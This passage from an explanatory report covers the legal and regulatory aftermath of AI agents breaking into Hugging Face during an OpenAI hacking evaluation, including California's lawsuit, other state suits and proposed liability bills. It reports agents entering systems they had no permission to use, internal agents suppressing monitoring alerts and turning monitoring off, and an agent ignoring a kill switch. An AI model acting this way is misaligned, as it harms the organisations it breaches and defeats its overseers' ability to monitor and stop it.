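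At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the appeals court's reasoning, since an employee is a person who can access a computer. The judge has since let part of the amended suit go ahead. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke Amazon's terms of service, and a shop's contract may prove a better basis for such a case than a 1986 hacking law.

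### Limits on a company's own agents

Companies publish less about how they restrict the agents they use themselves. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reports that the bank BNY was using two kinds of agent in June 2025. One found weaknesses in the bank's systems and wrote code to repair them, then asked a human manager for approval. The other validated payment instructions. Neither had broad access to company information. At the time, JPMorgan was deciding case by case how much access to give its agents. Both banks were limiting their agents a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the 2026 debate can't have been the original reason.

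Theo Wasserberg, a manager at the financial software company Embat, argues that agents should work under the mandates companies already use to let other people operate their accounts. A mandate sets limits, requires two approvals for some actions and records who authorised what. This is a better model than a shared password because the bank enforces the limits without needing to know the agent's reasoning.

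A spending limit that checks only single purchases can miss the total cost of a subscription. A tester reported that Muse had mistakenly signed up his dog for insurance at $888 a month, when he had previously paid $200. A rule that allowed any single purchase under $1,000 would have let this through, though over a year the policy would have cost $10,656 instead of $2,400. A useful limit therefore has to cover total spending over time and count all of a subscription's payments. It should also require approval for any new recurring charge.

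Most of these controls make agents less convenient to use. NewCore's gateway held requests made while the owners' laptops were shut, and the requests expired because nobody approved them. That was the right result for those requests, but a company that wants agents to finish work overnight would have to approve some kinds of access in advance.

### Continued demand for agents

Some businesses that shut out other companies' agents are still investing in their own. JPMorgan plans to put agents into products for its customers, according to The Paypers, and Schwab has launched an in-house AI assistant called Charley. A firm can control its own agent in ways that it can't control a customer's. Two financial firms are weak evidence about companies in general.

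Consumer use is better evidence of whether the debate reduced demand, since Muse launched after OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Millions of people still downloaded it, and Meta says about a quarter of those who set up an account return each day. OpenAI released its agent, Dots, a few weeks later. Growth might have been faster without the incidents, but there is no sign that customers have generally turned away from agents.

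The clearest change is in what businesses let people's agents do. JPMorgan and Citigroup let agents read account data but not make payments. Amazon blocks Muse, and The National Law Review reports that Delta and Yelp have blocked agents too. Muse's popularity explains some of this at least as well as the safety debate does. Before Muse launched, few customers had agents that could log in to a bank, so banks had little reason to write a policy for them.

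## Investigations, lawsuits and proposed rules

Nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face, which makes the intrusion hard to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

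Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A civil case would also be simpler if the agents were employees, because an employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this doctrine does not cover AI agents, which are not employees and have no legal duties of their own. He thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if the law gave them such duties, because the agents were pursuing the test score it had set as their goal. He compares them to a bouncer who breaks a patron's arm while working the door. The nightclub would be liable for that injury, but not if the bouncer had left his post to assault a romantic rival.

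The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the shopper as the person accessing the site, but Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell who that person is. The July agents had no customer, and the staff who started the evaluation had not asked for access to Hugging Face.

Some lawyers think recklessness could be enough to violate the act. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that one clause might apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it a connection to outside networks. But that clause covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so intent would still have to be shown. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, an argument that is stronger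 for later intrusions than for the one in July.

Federal officials have shown little interest in testing these theories. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

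Civil cases have a lower burden of proof than criminal ones, and a negligence claim would require showing only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Weil thought in July that this would be hard to show, given what OpenAI knew when it relaxed the safeguards. OpenAI later disclosed the June 27 alert, after which responders let the evaluation continue, and this disclosure makes the claim considerably stronger. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 31 that his company would not take legal action for now, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* A state has brought the most important case so far.

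### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the company's conduct. When he subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, he said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

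California is making two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight. A court can compare those assurances with OpenAI's reports, in which the company admits that it did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the July evaluation.

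The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This claim looks harder to prove because the known damage in July fell mainly on one company, and the state relies heavily on what might happen to power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI can also reply that it runs hacking tests to learn which safeguards a model needs.

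California is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 violations, they would together owe $400,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement or every misled user, which could make the total far larger. If it didn't, the orders would matter much more than the fines.

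The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The best evidence for this is the series of warnings in May and June. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The disclosure came too late to show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July, but it supports the request for an order covering future tests.

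OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed break-ins by their own models, but that does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and no other published case involved hundreds of agents or as many missed warnings. Pusateri's reply is more persuasive as a complaint about selective enforcement. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) suggests that California has an advantage because it is OpenAI's home state, but Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters there too.

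The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to the Australian case, where an agent entered a government health statistics portal in June. The state also says agents reached employee records at some organisations, including names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

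No court has ruled on any of this. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could reveal more about what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial would limit what the public learns.

### What "more than 80" counts

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times while testing them. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI disclosed these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may never have affected anyone outside the company.

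Bonta's public statements are less precise. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". Readers could take either phrase to mean there were 80 attacks like the one in July. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the cases, so even the attorney general may not know how serious most of them were.

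NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure is higher than both the number OpenAI has disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers have found. It cannot be compared directly with the number of organisations OpenAI has notified, which is more than 100, because one loss of control can affect several organisations or none.

### What the other states are suing over

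The Daily Caller News Foundation counts a dozen states suing OpenAI. Of the ten that are easy to identify, only California has a suit that is mainly about agents. Florida sued in June. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own courts, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Outside the courts, another coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the intrusion, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

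The lawsuits over harm from OpenAI's chatbot also mention agents, and the orders they request could restrict agent development. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack, and that Arkansas wants a court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. One complaint refers to "cyberhacking agents", according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The eight states also want to restrict work on models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). Florida has asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas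 OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

A few days before California filed, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Their suit goes further than California's by seeking to make the companies pause AI development altogether.

### Federal and foreign inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. Myrow writes that the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a case much like California's without proving that anyone intended to hack. The investigation was still open in November, and Myrow warned that such inquiries can take years.

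Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and chaired a hearing on September 30. Hawley says Sam Altman declined to appear. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents often work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail. He asked the government and developers to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

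Australia's prime minister announced a forensic inquiry after the June intrusion there, and the European Commission has had OpenAI's report on the German wiki since at least September. The EU AI Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents may not have applied, because thousands of edits to a little-used wiki do not clearly count as one.

### Two bills on liability

In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed addressing this problem with the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer could face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The bill would also cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage,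 according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

Under such a law, the July case would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and could hardly claim not to know about it. A court would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. Weil would avoid that question by making developers strictly liable, as the law does with keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals cause even if they took care.

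Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Declarations, drafts and a voluntary accord

Of the measures in the table, only the European reporting duty is binding on developers now.

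| Measure | What it contains | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Binding |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Liability for developers; the first also covers those who run agents | Proposed US laws |
| Reserve Bank of India guidance | Human oversight of models, with a way to shut them down | Draft, June 24, 2026 |
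| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Norwegian and Finnish declaration | Mandatory tests before release | Political call, no legal force |
| UN scientific panel's report | A definition of loss of control | Advice, no legal force |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29. President Trump called it "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, replied at the hearing the next day that companies could simply stop being morally bound. Nobody can enforce the accord itself, but it may still matter in court. California accuses OpenAI of giving the public false assurances about safety, and a company that promised outside audits and then skipped them could face a similar accusation.

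The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, announced *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September. According to Hindustan Times, it calls for international standards and a legal ban on selling systems that fail safety and control tests. The ban would apply more readily to a product such as Muse than to the July case, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model that most of the attackers ran on. Rules that only require checks before a model's release would not cover internal testing and training.

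The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report to the General Assembly the same month. The panel defines loss of control broadly, as any failure to direct, constrain or stop a system. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents within an hour of noticing them in July, but it had failed to constrain them, so its incident would arguably qualify. A reporting law that used this definition would therefore need a severity threshold. It is unclear whether all 80 of OpenAI's cases would meet the definition.

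The Reserve Bank of India published its draft before the Hugging Face attack. The draft would require banks and other regulated firms to classify their models by factors such as their autonomy and the actions they can take. People would have to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond when staff activated such a switch. If that is correct, firms would need to test the switch as well as install it.

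### The case against new rules

Most opponents of regulation in Washington argue that it would help China. Trump has repeatedly rejected further rules, saying they could hinder American technology. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party.

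RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Hawley's plan is unfair, comparing it to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers got away in one of its cars. The comparison works for people who use AI to commit crimes, but in July the AI acted on its own. A closer comparison would be a car that drove itself through a shop window during the manufacturer's own test, and few people would object to the manufacturer paying for that damage.

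Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that hacking laws should be neutral about technology and that it is unclear whether an amendment aimed at these incidents would help.

People who oppose one kind of restriction on AI do not always oppose liability. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown but said that developers are liable if their models cause real-world damage. Hawley wants liability but rejects any exemption from competition law that would let AI companies work together. Amodei's plan for shared limits may need such an exemption. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes the "liability exemption" that he says the companies want.

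The argument about China depends on how much new rules would slow American developers. Monitoring agents takes a lot of computing power, but OpenAI already does it without a liability law, so such a law would raise expenses most for companies that don't.
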